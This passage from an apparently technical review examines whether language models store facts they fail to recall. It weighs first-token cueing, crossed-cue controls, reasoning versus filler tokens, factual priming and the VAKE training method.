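But a list of options lets a model use the forward link. If "Love and Money" is on the list, the model can recall that band's bassist and match the name to the one in the question. The options may also make some reverse questions easy. In the researchers' example, the question asks which band Paterson formed with three people from Friends Again, and one of the four options is "Friends Again".

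The multiple-choice results suggest that the model stores the fact in some form, which is enough to make its failure to name the band a recall failure. They do not show that it stores a link from Paterson to the band, so the remedy might still be more training, on text that mentions the bassist before the band.

### Facts that models recover by reasoning

In models trained to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning mainly helps models recall stored facts.

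The comparison favours encoded facts, because many of them had fewer answers to correct. A model may have already passed three of the four questions about an encoded fact, so that reasoning had to correct only one. It had more likely failed all four questions about a fact it could not supply even with the passage. The strongest models also have few unencoded facts, with about 40 for Gemini-3-Pro. The comparison is more reliable for GPT-5-mini, which has roughly 360. Reasoning recovered 19% of these, compared with 52% of the facts that the model had encoded but not directly recalled.

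Reasoning raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of rare encoded facts by 20.1 points and of popular ones by 11.3. Calderon and colleagues describe the gains as largest where direct recall is weakest, but the model had far fewer failures to correct on popular facts. Reasoning corrected about 73% of those failures and about 55% of the failures on rare facts.

These recoveries are better evidence of stored facts than the passage tests are, because the researchers added nothing to the prompt that could reveal the answer. For 21.5% of the facts, GPT-5 failed at least one of the four questions without reasoning but passed all four when allowed to reason. It must have drawn the answers from its weights, either by recalling them or by inferring them from other stored facts. Inference seems less likely for most of them, since each question concerned a single fact and the researchers had tried to remove guessable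 answers.

### Later evidence

Calderon and Yona (2026) summarised the findings in August in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, using the same 13 models, the newest from late 2025. Two other 2026 papers tested the broader claim with different methods.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) looked for recall failures without using any cue. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion weights by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded only correct answers, told the models to answer without reasoning, and removed every test question that asked about a fact in the training questions. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. Across the models and datasets, accuracy rose by an average of about 27% relative to its starting level.

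The training could not have taught the models the answers to the test questions, so the models probably already stored the facts behind their new correct answers. Some of the gain may have come from learning to guess better or to give the expected level of detail. Ordinary training on the correct answers should have taught some of this too, yet it left Llama's accuracy at 29.5%. Yang and colleagues also found that the original models could usually produce the newly correct answers at least once in 256 attempts, although with that many attempts some answers could be correct by chance.

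The method failed on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult questions, where Llama's accuracy fell from 5.4% to 4.7%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models produced correct answers too rarely for the training to reinforce them. The models also may not have stored most of those facts.

*Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a less favourable result from a recognition test. When models failed to recall a fact, they answered the matching recognition question correctly in 37.8% of cases, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. A model can store a fact and fail to recognise it, but failing both tests gives no reason to think that the fact was stored.

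## Experiments with the first token of the answer

Sok and colleagues gave the model the first token of the correct answer and tested whether it could supply the rest, whereas Calderon and colleagues tried to keep the answer out of their passages. The first token always reveals something about the answer, so a corrected error is evidence of a stored fact only if that token does not explain the correction.

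### How first-token cueing works

Sok and colleagues use an ordinary closed-book prompt but start the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer, then let the model continue by greedy decoding. In the Marlow Street example, where the model had answered "Edwin Hale", the reply would now start with "Ruth". The cue has corrected the error if the model continues with "Calloway" and has failed if it continues with "Pemberton".

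The main results cover only questions whose answers have at least two tokens, because a one-token cue would give away the whole of a one-token answer. This excludes about a tenth of the English questions.

The researchers tested 16 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters. The questions came from three English collections (TriviaQA, NQ-Open and WebQuestions) and from MKQA, which has the same questions in many languages. The researchers used its English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean versions.

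The cue raised accuracy for every model on every collection and in every language. On the English collections, it corrected between 21.6% and 48.6% of each model's errors. It also made some correct answers wrong.

| Model | Wrong without the cue | Errors the cue corrected | Correct answers the cue spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 93.8% | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3% | 44.6% | 4.9% |
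| Llama-3.2 3B | 48.4% | 48.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 37.8% | 46.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 25.0% | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 44.5% | 4.8% |

For Llama-3.1 8B, this means the cue corrected about 2,140 wrong answers and turned about 420 correct answers wrong. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue still corrected 40% to 50% of errors in all but the three weakest models.

Other ways of starting the reply did not help. Starting with a random token lowered accuracy in all 16 models, by 22.7 points on average. The researchers also started the two larger Llama models' replies with the most probable incorrect first token, which lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points. Starting Llama-3.1 8B's reply with "Given the question, my answer is:" changed its accuracy by less than one point.

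These controls show that the gain depends on which token the researchers supply, but not that the model had stored the answer. A model whose reply starts with "Edwin" is very unlikely to name Ruth Calloway, so a wrong first token would lower accuracy whether the right one helps the model recall the answer or makes the answer easier to guess.

### Why the first token matters

Sok and colleagues chose the first token partly because models are least certain there. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. When Llama-3.1 8B answered TriviaQA questions, entropy was highest at the first token and then dropped sharply.

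First-token entropy also predicted errors. When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, the correct one had lower first-token entropy 63% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. For Llama-3.1 8B, first-token entropy predicted errors almost as well as the average entropy of the whole answer.

In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) found a similar pattern in four older models, on tasks that included summarising text. By the same measure, entropy distinguished the first token of a false passage from accurate text nearly 80% of the time, but it did little better than chance on later tokens.

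High uncertainty at the start of the answer shows where the model selects its answer, but not whether it stores the right one. A model that stores no facts about the library would also spread probability across "Edwin", "Ruth" and "Martin", and its uncertainty would be much lower for the surname once it had generated a first name.

The researchers then supplied longer and longer pieces of the correct answer to see how much the model needed to correct each error. For Llama-3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all the longer pieces combined. Guessing could also produce this pattern, because the first token of a name often rules out most of the alternatives. Some errors remained even when the researchers supplied the entire answer, including 19% of those made by Llama-3.1 70B. This can happen when the model adds to a complete answer, as when Llama-3.1 8B turned "Colorado"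 into "Colorado River".

A model that starts its answer with the correct token often still gets the rest wrong. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in a separate paper also titled *On the Tip of the Tongue*, edited the final internal state of eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights so that the correct first token scored about as high as it typically does when the model answers correctly. The models then started with that token in 83% to 92% of the cases they had previously got wrong, but the full answer was correct in only 30.5% to 38.0%. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Sok and colleagues because the questions came from a different collection.

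### How much the first token gives away

The first token can make an answer easier to guess. For example, someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. In the English collections, the first token averaged between three and four characters, and for 20% to 31% of questions it was a single character. Longer first tokens produced larger gains, so some of the benefit probably came from the information in the cue. Even with single-character tokens, though, the share of Llama-3.1 8B's answers that exactly matched a listed answer rose by 12.4 points.

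The results in other languages also suggest that the gain depends on how much information the first token gives about the answer. Llama-3.1 8B gained 26.7 points in Spanish but only 15.7 in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter. It gained 18 to 19 points in Chinese and Korean, where a single character narrows the answer much more than a Cyrillic letter does.

Averaged over the 16 models, the cue corrected 65.5% of errors when the model had ranked the correct first token second to fifth, and 30.3% when it had ranked that token below the top thousand. If the cue helped only by adding information, we might expect the opposite, with the largest gains where the token was most surprising to the model. The result fits the idea that the model was already close to the answer. It could also mean that the questions with low-ranked first tokens were harder, with answers that are difficult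 to guess even from the first token.

Sok and colleagues also compared the cue with the model's own candidates. They took enough of the most probable first tokens to cover 95% of the probability, completed an answer from each, and checked whether any was correct. For 43% of Llama-3.1 8B's errors, the correct first token was already among these candidates, so the cue mostly selected an existing option. Of the other 57% of errors, the cue corrected 40.4%, while at least one of the model's own candidates led to a correct answer for 24.8%.

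The researchers then tested whether the cue helped most when it was enough to identify the answer, using only questions where the correct start was not a candidate. The cue beat the model's candidates by about 8 points when only one answer in the collection began with the cued token, and by 10 to 16 points when 2 to 20 answers did. Sok and colleagues take this as a sign of recall, because a shared start cannot identify the answer without the question. But unique starts may belong to more obscure names, which the models were less likely to have stored. The advantage shrank to 1 or 2 points when more than 20 answers shared the start, as we would expect if the cue had to carry some information to help.

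None of these comparisons measures how often a model would complete the answer by guessing. Repeating the test with each question's subject hidden would give an estimate.

### Errors that sampled reasoning also solves

Sok and colleagues also tested whether reasoning could correct the errors without leaking any of the answer. They sampled 16 reasoning traces per question from two models, with no cue, and counted a question as solved if any of the 16 answers was correct. Reasoning corrected 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected for Llama-3.1 8B, and 62% for Llama-3.1 70B. The models can therefore reach many of these answers without being given the first token.

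The overlap is less striking when we compare it with the success rate on all errors, which was 59% for the smaller model and 47% for the larger. Some questions are easier to guess than others, and both methods should do better on those. Having 16 attempts also makes a lucky guess more likely.

Sok and colleagues say that Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model succeeds in any of 16 reasoning attempts. Calderon and colleagues' criterion was stricter, because they tested encoding without reasoning and required a majority of correct responses. The 77% and 62% figures show how often a model can reach the answer, which does not establish that it stores the fact.

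### The crossed-cue control

The most informative experiment compares a correct start to the answer with an equally plausible wrong one. Suppose one question asks which city hosted the 1900 Olympics (Paris) and another asks which hosted the 1908 Olympics (London). If a model has only the information that the answer is a city, "P" and "L" should be equally useful starts for either question. If it stores the fact about 1900, it should continue "P" with more confidence when the question is about 1900 than when it is about 1908.

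The control has five steps:

1. The researchers select questions for which the correct first token is not among the model's own candidates. In these cases, the cue is most likely to work only by supplying information.
2. A separate language model sorts the answers into seven types, such as person, location and date. The researchers pair questions of the same type from the same collection, and check that neither first token could start a correct answer to the other question.
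3. They choose pairs in which the model gave the two starts similar probabilities before seeing any cue. The main results include only questions for which one start was at most about 2.7 times as probable as the other.
4. Each question receives its own first token in one run and its partner's in another. The model would therefore continue the 1900 question once from "P" and once from "L", and do the same for the 1908 question.
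5. They compare the average entropy of the two continuations of each question. The one with lower entropy is the one the model wrote more confidently.

Swapping the tokens matters because some tokens are easy to continue regardless of the question. For example, a model that has written "Leon" will often add "ardo". Each token is the correct start for one question in a pair and the wrong start for the other, so this advantage cancels out over the pair.

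| Model | Questions | Answer changed by correct start | Answer changed by wrong start | More confident after correct start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2,332 | 74% | 78% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1,485 | 60% | 63% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2,845 | 83% | 89% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,760 | 80% | 83% | 60.0% |

All four models continued the correct start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. With this many questions, the difference is too large to be due to luck. A model's confidence in its continuation could therefore often identify the correct start, even when the model had given that start a low probability.

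Without a cue, Llama-3.1 8B matched the listed answer exactly on 15.3% of these questions. Choosing the more confident of the two continuations raised this to 25.3%, while always using the correct start raised it to 30.1%. For the 70B model, choosing by confidence achieved only about 30% of the gain from always using the correct start.

Yet the models followed a wrong start at least as readily as a correct one. The wrong start usually led to an answer of the right type, such as another city, and almost never to a correct answer. The method partly guarantees a change, because a reply that begins with "L" can hardly continue as "Paris". Still, a changed answer is almost no evidence that the start was correct, so a study that counted every change as a recovered memory would count wrong starts as successes too.

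### How strong is a preference of 60 to 67%?

Llama-3.1 8B could reach 66.7% by always favouring the correct start on a third of the questions and choosing at random on the rest, since 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. It could also do so by slightly favouring the correct start on almost every question. Under the first explanation, Gemma's 60% would mean that it always favours the correct start on a fifth of the questions.

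Even if we assume that the models clearly recognised some questions, half of Llama-3.1 8B's correct preferences would come from those questions and half from lucky choices. For Gemma, two-thirds would be luck. The result is therefore weak evidence that a model stores any one fact, such as who designed the Marlow Street Library, and much better evidence about the set of questions as a whole.

Answer type explains little of the preference. The seven types are broad, so a question that needs a city could receive the start of a country's name. The researchers therefore repeated the test on Llama-3.1 8B with narrower types, this time adding up the confidence differences across each pair. The correct starts won in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 72.2% for the broad types.

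General knowledge is harder to exclude. A question about a French painter may make "Jean" easier to continue than "Hiroshi", even for a model that stores nothing about that painter. Matching the starts by probability reduces this problem, because the model usually already assigns "Jean" a higher probability. But two starts can be equally probable while the details of the question favour the completion of only one. Running the same control on events from after the models' training would show how much of the preference general knowledge explains.

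The model may also associate the subject with the answer without storing the relation between them. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. The paper found that errors based on such associations look much like correct recall inside the network. For a Llama model, methods for detecting false answers scored 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors, where 0.5 is chance, but 0.86 to 0.93 on errors without a strong association with the subject.

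If Ruth Calloway had been the library's first librarian as well as its designer, a model might confidently complete "Ruth" with "Calloway" because it linked her name with the building. This stored link would help the model answer correctly, but the model could be just as confident if the question asked who had paid for the library.

### Finding the correct start without help

Sok and colleagues searched for correct starts by having Llama-3.1 8B answer each question 36 times, once for each letter of the English alphabet and each digit. Each time, they took the most probable first token that began with that character and let the model continue. At least one of the 36 answers was correct for 64.2% of questions.

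The model usually failed to pick that answer. Choosing the answer with the highest overall probability raised exact-match accuracy from 50.0% to 52.2%. Beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most probable ones, gave 53.0%, and supplying the correct first token gave 64.9%.

When its original answer started with the wrong character, the model continued from the correct character more confidently than from the typical alternative 82.7% of the time, but more confidently than from its original choice only 39.9% of the time. In the library example, the model might be surer of "Ruth" than of "Martin" or "Clara" but surest of "Edwin", its original answer. The crossed-cue control could not show this because it compared the correct start with another start outside the model's candidates.

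*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion with a different method. It finds that a model can settle on a wrong answer before stating it, so an early commitment shows the model's preference but not whether the answer is true.

### Commitment to a wrong first token

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) measured the total probability that models give to first tokens that could begin an accepted answer when they answer wrongly. In one example, the answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "St" 0.115 and "C" 0.131, and all the correct first tokens together had about 0.50. It wrote "Mos", which had 0.312, because greedy decoding picks the single most probable token.

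In nine models trained to follow instructions, 16% to 47% of wrong answers, depending on the model, occurred even though the model gave a total probability of at least 0.2 to first tokens that begin a correct answer. The share was highest in the largest models. Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models "misfire more often on what they know".

In most of these errors, the model began with a token that fitted the correct answer but then completed a wrong one, for example by writing "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith. Many names start with "Adam", so a high probability for that token is poor evidence that the model gave much probability to Adam Smith. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate the correct name from others that start the same way. Only 2.9% to 10.2% of all errors were cases in which the model put a probability of at least 0.2 on correct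 first tokens but wrote a token that could not start a correct answer.

The grading may also have inflated the larger figures. Yeom and colleagues marked an answer wrong unless its text matched a listed answer, and Llama-3.1 70B scored 44.7% on their sample from TriviaQA and NQ-Open. Sok and colleagues used a language model as the judge and measured 90.9% for Llama-3.1 70B on TriviaQA and 54.0% on NQ-Open. The prompts and samples differed, but some of the answers that Yeom and colleagues marked wrong were probably correct but worded differently, and these would often begin with a correct token.

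Adding up the probabilities of the different spellings before choosing, as the Saint Basil's example suggests, rarely helps large models trained to follow instructions. Among errors where the first token was wrong but the model put at least 0.2 probability on correct starts, this corrected 2.4% for Llama-3.1 70B and 1.8% for Qwen2.5 72B. In these models, one wrong token usually had more probability than all the correct starts combined.

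## Facts the model supplies to itself

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote or selected the cue, often using the answer itself. A model that reasons before answering can write its own cues. If asked who designed the Marlow Street Library, it might first write that the library opened in 1931 and that the city held a design competition, and then name Ruth Calloway.

The sentences a model writes for itself come from its weights, so they can't add outside information. They could still help in the same ways as a researcher's cue, by aiding recall, making the name easier to infer or guess, or giving the network more tokens to process.

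### Reasoning on and off

In *Thinking to recall*, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) describe experiments they ran with four colleagues to find out why reasoning helps models recall simple facts. The team used three models that can run with reasoning on or off: Google's Gemini-2.5 Flash and Gemini-2.5 Pro, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so its stored facts are the same.

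Most of the questions required only one fact. The team used 1,000 from SimpleQA Verified, a collection of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, limited to the four kinds of question used in *Inside-Out*, such as who wrote a particular book. They sampled 100 answers to each question and compared pass@k in the two modes.

All three models had higher pass@k with reasoning on, in both collections, and a gap remained when k was large. The lasting gap means that some answers appear with reasoning but almost never without it. Gekhman and Herzig call these answers "effectively unreachable" without reasoning. If reasoning only raised the probability of answers the model already gave sometimes, the gap should almost vanish at large k. For example, a model that gives the right name 5% of the time without reasoning and 50% with it would score 99.4% without reasoning and almost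 exactly 100% with it at k = 100.

The sampling settings may account for part of that unreachability. The team used top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold. Suppose a model gives "Edwin" a probability of 0.70, "Martin" 0.15 and "Ruth" 0.12. With a threshold of 0.8, the program can draw only "Edwin" or "Martin", so "Ruth" never appears, however many samples are taken. With a threshold of 0.95, the program can also draw "Ruth".

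The share was 0.95 in both modes for Gemini-2.5 Flash. For Qwen3-32B, it was 0.95 with reasoning and 0.8 without, as the developer recommends. The lower share puts the mode without reasoning at a disadvantage when k is large. The first-token experiments by Sok and colleagues showed that even a share of 0.95 excludes many correct answers.

Varied guessing also raises pass@k. If a model always answers "Edwin Hale" without reasoning, but picks at random among 50 architects when it reasons, reasoning would raise its pass@100 from zero to 87% even though it stores nothing about the library. The EntityQuestions answers are hard to guess, which limits this problem, but a SimpleQA question that asks for a year may have only a few dozen plausible answers.

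Accuracy on a single try is a safer measure, because spreading guesses more widely does not raise it. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) measured it in three open-weight models, both with reasoning and with the reasoning forced to be blank. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B answered 45.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly without reasoning and 60.1% with it. A model with 1.5 billion weights improved only from 11.8% to 12.7%. So reasoning can help a model answer simple questions, but these comparisons do not show whether the content of the reasoning matters.

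### Filler in place of reasoning

To test the effect of extra tokens alone, Gekhman and Herzig's team replaced each reasoning trace with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, before the model answered the question. Compared with reasoning switched off, this raised Gemini-2.5 Flash's accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

With its own reasoning traces, the model scored 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, excluding 25 and 39 of the 1,000 questions, respectively. Even if it had answered every excluded question correctly, the filler would account for at least 60% of reasoning's gain on SimpleQA Verified and 75% on EntityQuestions. On a single try, most of the benefit therefore did not depend on the trace's content.

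Gekhman and Herzig stress that filler never fully matched real reasoning on a measure that combines the gains in pass@k across all values of k. The content of the trace may therefore matter more for answers the model rarely produces than for its typical answer.

On SimpleQA Verified, pass@k generally improved as the filler grew to 2,048 tokens, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. *Reading Between the Dots* reports a similar pattern in DeepSeek V3, which had to recall a number and add another to it, as in "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% with 100 to 500 filler items. Filler placed before the question did not help.

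The filler "Let me think" contains no information about any question, so leakage cannot explain these gains. If the model answers correctly only after the filler, it has recalled the answer from its weights, inferred it from them, or made a better guess. Filler is therefore useful for finding recall failures and as a control for other cues.

The gain may not come entirely from extra computation. The filler ran in reasoning mode, while the baseline had reasoning off, and a model may answer differently in the two modes. Longer filler helped more than very short filler in the same mode, so the change of mode cannot explain the whole gain. Baherwani and colleagues do not credit computation alone, because inserting tokens also changes the positions of the other tokens and how the network attends to them.

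One of the team's examples shows how little a reasoning trace may need to contain. When asked "What year was Mary Engle Pennington inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame?" with reasoning off, Gemini-2.5 Flash answered 2019. With reasoning on, it restated the question, planned a web search it couldn't run, and correctly answered 2018. Long filler also led to 2018, while one short piece of filler led to a wrong answer. But the original answer was only one year off, so a small change in the probabilities of 2018 and 2019 could have produced the same result.

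### Related facts compared with filler

The team's second explanation is factual priming: writing related facts makes the answer easier to recall. They compare it to spreading activation in human memory. To test it, they turned each reasoning trace into a short list of facts:

1. Gemini-2.5 Pro extracted every complete statement of fact, leaving out plans, comments on the question and isolated names.
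2. Gemini-2.5 Flash removed any fact that only repeated information from the question.
3. Gemini-2.5 Pro removed statements that linked the correct answer to the question. It then did the same for the answer the model had originally given, which was sometimes different.

The researchers gave Gemini-2.5 Flash the remaining facts in two ways. In one condition, a list of these facts replaced the reasoning trace. In the other, reasoning was off and the list appeared in the prompt as additional context. Each condition had its own filler of about the same length. For the lists in the prompt, the filler was the sentence "There is no factual information in the context", repeated as needed.

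Facts worked considerably better than filler in both conditions. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with the facts extracted from it worked as well as keeping the full trace. The team points out that the list of facts is much shorter, but using it doesn't reduce the computation needed to answer, because the model had to write the whole trace before anyone could extract the facts.

Yan and colleagues changed the instructions when they added a triple. This experiment avoids that problem by using the same instructions in the prompt with facts and the prompt with filler, including permission to ignore unhelpful context. The difference in results must therefore come from the list.

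The list could still contain the answer. Gekhman and Herzig write in their summary that the filtering removed "explicit mentions of the final target answer", but in the main experiment the filtering model had instructions to keep a fact that mentioned the answer without connecting it to the question. For the Marlow Street question, it would delete "Ruth Calloway designed the Marlow Street Library" but could keep "Ruth Calloway designed several public buildings in the 1930s". A model that reads the second sentence just before the question hardly needs to recall the name.

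The team chose the looser rule because a model trying to remember a name may list several candidates, and deleting only the correct one would leave a list of wrong answers for it to copy. They also tested a stricter filter, with reasoning off, that removed every fact mentioning the answer, including more general or more specific versions of it. The remaining facts helped less than before but still clearly more than filler, so mentions of the answer explain only part of the main result.

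The strict version is the best evidence for factual priming, but it leaves two other explanations open. A list without the answer can still narrow the choice, for example by stating that the designer was a woman who trained in Glasgow. The facts may also be a result of recall rather than its cause. If the network has already retrieved Calloway's name before it writes anything, it may generate facts that fit her, and those facts will then make a second run more likely to produce the same name.

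A stronger control would use true facts of the same kind that the model wrote while answering a different question. Facts about another library, for example, would show the benefit of reading about architects and buildings in general. To test whether the facts cause recall, researchers could take them from a database before the model sees the question, so that its eventual answer couldn't influence the selection. Models also write some false facts, and the team found that traces containing them lead to fewer correct answers.

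### The tenth king of Nepal

The team illustrates factual priming with the question "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" The answer is Birendra, who came to the throne in 1972. With reasoning off, Gemini-2.5 Flash named Jitari Malla, who did not belong to the Shah dynasty the question is about. With reasoning on, it listed ten kings and answered correctly.

The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king, turned reasoning off and put the remaining facts in the prompt. The model again answered Birendra. When they replaced those facts with filler of the same length, it answered Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, the seventh king. Gekhman and Herzig describe the first nine kings as a "semantic warm-up" that prepares the network to recall the tenth.

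But the list also supplies most of the information needed to answer the question. It identifies Mahendra as the ninth king, so the model only has to recall who succeeded him. "Mahendra was the ninth king" is then a bridging fact, like the fact that Tom Gores owns the Detroit Pistons. A reader who knows that Birendra followed Mahendra, but has never counted the kings, could infer the answer from the list.

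Elimination would help too. Twelve members of the Shah dynasty reigned, and removing the nine on the list leaves Birendra, Dipendra and Gyanendra. A model that stores only the twelve names would therefore improve its chance of guessing correctly from one in twelve to one in three.

The list also clarifies whether the question counts Gyanendra's first reign. In November 1950, the government put the three-year-old Gyanendra on the throne for about two months while King Tribhuvan was in exile. If Gyanendra counts as the ninth king, then Mahendra is the tenth and Birendra the eleventh. The list goes straight from Tribhuvan to Mahendra, which shows that the question leaves out that reign.

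Answering this question may therefore take more than one step. A model may store "Birendra was the tenth king" as a single fact, or it may store only who succeeded whom and have to count nine steps from the first king of Nepal. Models are bad at such chains without written reasoning. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested three large models on chains of Wikidata facts that all three could recall individually. With reasoning off, the models combined two facts correctly 37% to 64% of the time, and four or more facts at most 12% of the time.

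The example does show that the model stored something useful, because Birendra's name was not in the list and the model supplied it. What it had trouble with may have been counting. Variations on the prompt could separate the explanations:

| Added to the prompt | What a correct answer would suggest |
|---|---|
| "Mahendra was the ninth king." | The model needed only the bridging fact |
| The nine names in random order, without numbers | Elimination may be enough |
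| The first eight kings in order | The model can continue the sequence without the bridging fact |
| Facts about Nepal's monarchy that neither name kings nor give dates | Related facts can prime recall |

Only the last prompt would test priming by itself. Even then, a fact about the Shah dynasty might help by steering the model away from rulers such as Jitari Malla. The objection about counting applies less to the questions from EntityQuestions, since a book's author or a singer's record label doesn't depend on a position in a sequence. So the success of the fact lists on those questions is better evidence for priming than the Nepal example.

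### Training a model to write useful facts

Having a model write down relevant knowledge before answering predates today's reasoning models. In generated-knowledge prompting, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model writes statements related to a question and then receives them as extra input. In recitation, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2023, the model writes out a relevant passage from memory and then answers. Awakening-Augmented Generation, from 2024, trains one component to write a short synthetic document and another to create small, question-specific additions to the model's weights.

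VAKE, the training method in the paper by Ying and colleagues, rewards a model for writing facts that help another model answer. The first stage, Priming, uses two copies of the same model. The first copy receives a question and up to ten retrieved triples, and adds triples of its own. The second copy, whose weights stay fixed during training, reads the question and both sets of triples, then answers.

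The writer's reward depends on that answer. An exact match adds 0.6, and word overlap, measured by F1, adds up to 0.4. If the correct answer is "Ruth Calloway", the full name earns 1, while "Calloway" has an F1 of 2/3 and earns 0.4 × 2/3 ≈ 0.27. The writer also gets a small bonus for triples in the right format and a penalty for malformed ones.

For each question, the writer makes eight attempts. The training algorithm scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts lead to the correct answer and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempts then score about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, and training makes the triples in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight attempts get the same reward, they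 all score zero and the model learns almost nothing about the answer from that question.

In the second stage, called Reasoning, the model learns to write a reasoning trace and answer without a frozen partner. Ying and colleagues trained models on three collections of multi-hop questions and tested them on new questions from the same collections. They also tested the models trained on one of these, HotpotQA, on four other collections. The table gives average accuracy. Every method received the same retrieved triples.

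| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: training collections | Other collections | Qwen3-8B: training collections | Other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 24.4% | 27.6% | 26.4% | 28.9% |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 24.0% | 29.7% | 26.1% | 39.3% |
| Recitation prompt | 28.2% | 38.2% | 30.9% | 37.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, with reasoning | 27.1% | 32.5% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
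| VAKE's first stage, with inserted triples | 31.3% | 33.9% | 33.2% | 36.2% |
| Both stages, with reasoning only | 33.1% | 38.9% | 34.5% | 41.4% |

The inserted triples raised average accuracy on the training collections by almost 7 points for both models. Because the answering model's weights did not change, the improvement must have come from the triples. The second stage raised accuracy further, including when the model reasoned without inserting any triples.

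The triples helped much less on questions that need only one fact, raising Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 2.1 points on Natural Questions, 2.4 on TriviaQA and 0.8 on PopQA. The larger average gain on the other collections came mainly from Bamboogle, a small set of multi-hop questions, where accuracy rose from 12.0% to 32.0%. An untrained model told to ask and answer its own follow-up questions scored 41.6% there, the same as the fully trained model.

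With Qwen2.5-7B, recitation scored 34.8% on Natural Questions, compared with 33.2% for the fully trained model. Prompting alone can therefore provide much of the benefit of writing out facts. VAKE's advantage is clearest on multi-hop questions like those in its training data.

### Where the inserted facts come from

Ying and colleagues report that, across six models, 80.3% to 95.8% of the inserted triples came from the model's parameters. They gave GPT-4o the retrieved triples and each inserted one. If GPT-4o could derive the inserted triple from the retrieved ones, it labelled the triple as coming from the context. Otherwise, it labelled the triple "parameter-originated".

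A triple labelled parameter-originated was not copied from the retrieved triples, but it may not be a fact the model recalled. The false triple "Marlow Street Library, designed by, Edwin Hale" would get the label, and so would a triple that restated part of the question. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had one of the highest shares of parameter-originated triples, at 95.0%, yet it was the only model for which inserted triples could fail to help, so a high share evidently does not require much useful knowledge.

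A more serious problem is that the inserted triples may state the answer. Suppose the question is "In which city was the designer of the Marlow Street Library born?" and the answer is Norwich. The writer could add the triple "Marlow Street Library, designed by, Ruth Calloway" and leave the frozen model to recall where Calloway was born. It could also add "Ruth Calloway, born in, Norwich", and then the frozen model would only have to copy the city. Both triples would count as parameter-originated and could earn the full reward, but training should favour the second because it makes a correct answer more certain.

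Ying and colleagues deleted retrieved triples that contained the answer, but they describe no such filter for the triples that the writer inserted. Inserted triples could state the answer and still count as a success, because they only had to turn a wrong answer into a right one. Ying and colleagues call what the writer put in the object position "answer-bearing information", which suggests that the triples often stated the answer.

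If so, the writer is answering the question in a triple and the frozen model is repeating it. VAKE could still be a good way to train models, and the answer would still come from the writer's weights, but the experiment would not show that partially relevant context helps a model recall something. Researchers could check by deleting every inserted triple that contains the answer and measuring how much of the gain remains.

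A test in which the writer received no retrieved triples gives better evidence that the facts come from the weights. On 2WikiMultiHop, the frozen model answered correctly 24.2% of the time with an untrained writer and 30.0% of the time with a writer trained in the first stage. Nothing in the prompt could have supplied the additional correct answers. Some may have come from the training data, because Ying and colleagues trained on about 14,000 questions from the same collection and do not describe removing test questions that shared facts with the training questions.

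The first stage also made the writer slightly more accurate when it answered directly, without inserted triples. Accuracy rose from 27.2% to 28.5% on 2WikiMultiHop, from 32.7% to 37.2% on HotpotQA and from 13.4% to 16.4% on MuSiQue, the third training collection. Learning to write linking facts may therefore have made some facts easier to recall, but the model could also have learned the kind of answer each collection requires.

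The trained 7B model could not reliably recall even facts it had written itself. In the test that hid the objects of its correct triples, it restored only 35.2% of them. The untrained models did worse, but the test favored the trained model by using triples that model had chosen to write. The trained model may have failed so often because it needs the original question to recall a fact, or because some gaps had several valid answers.

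### Rewarding only the answer

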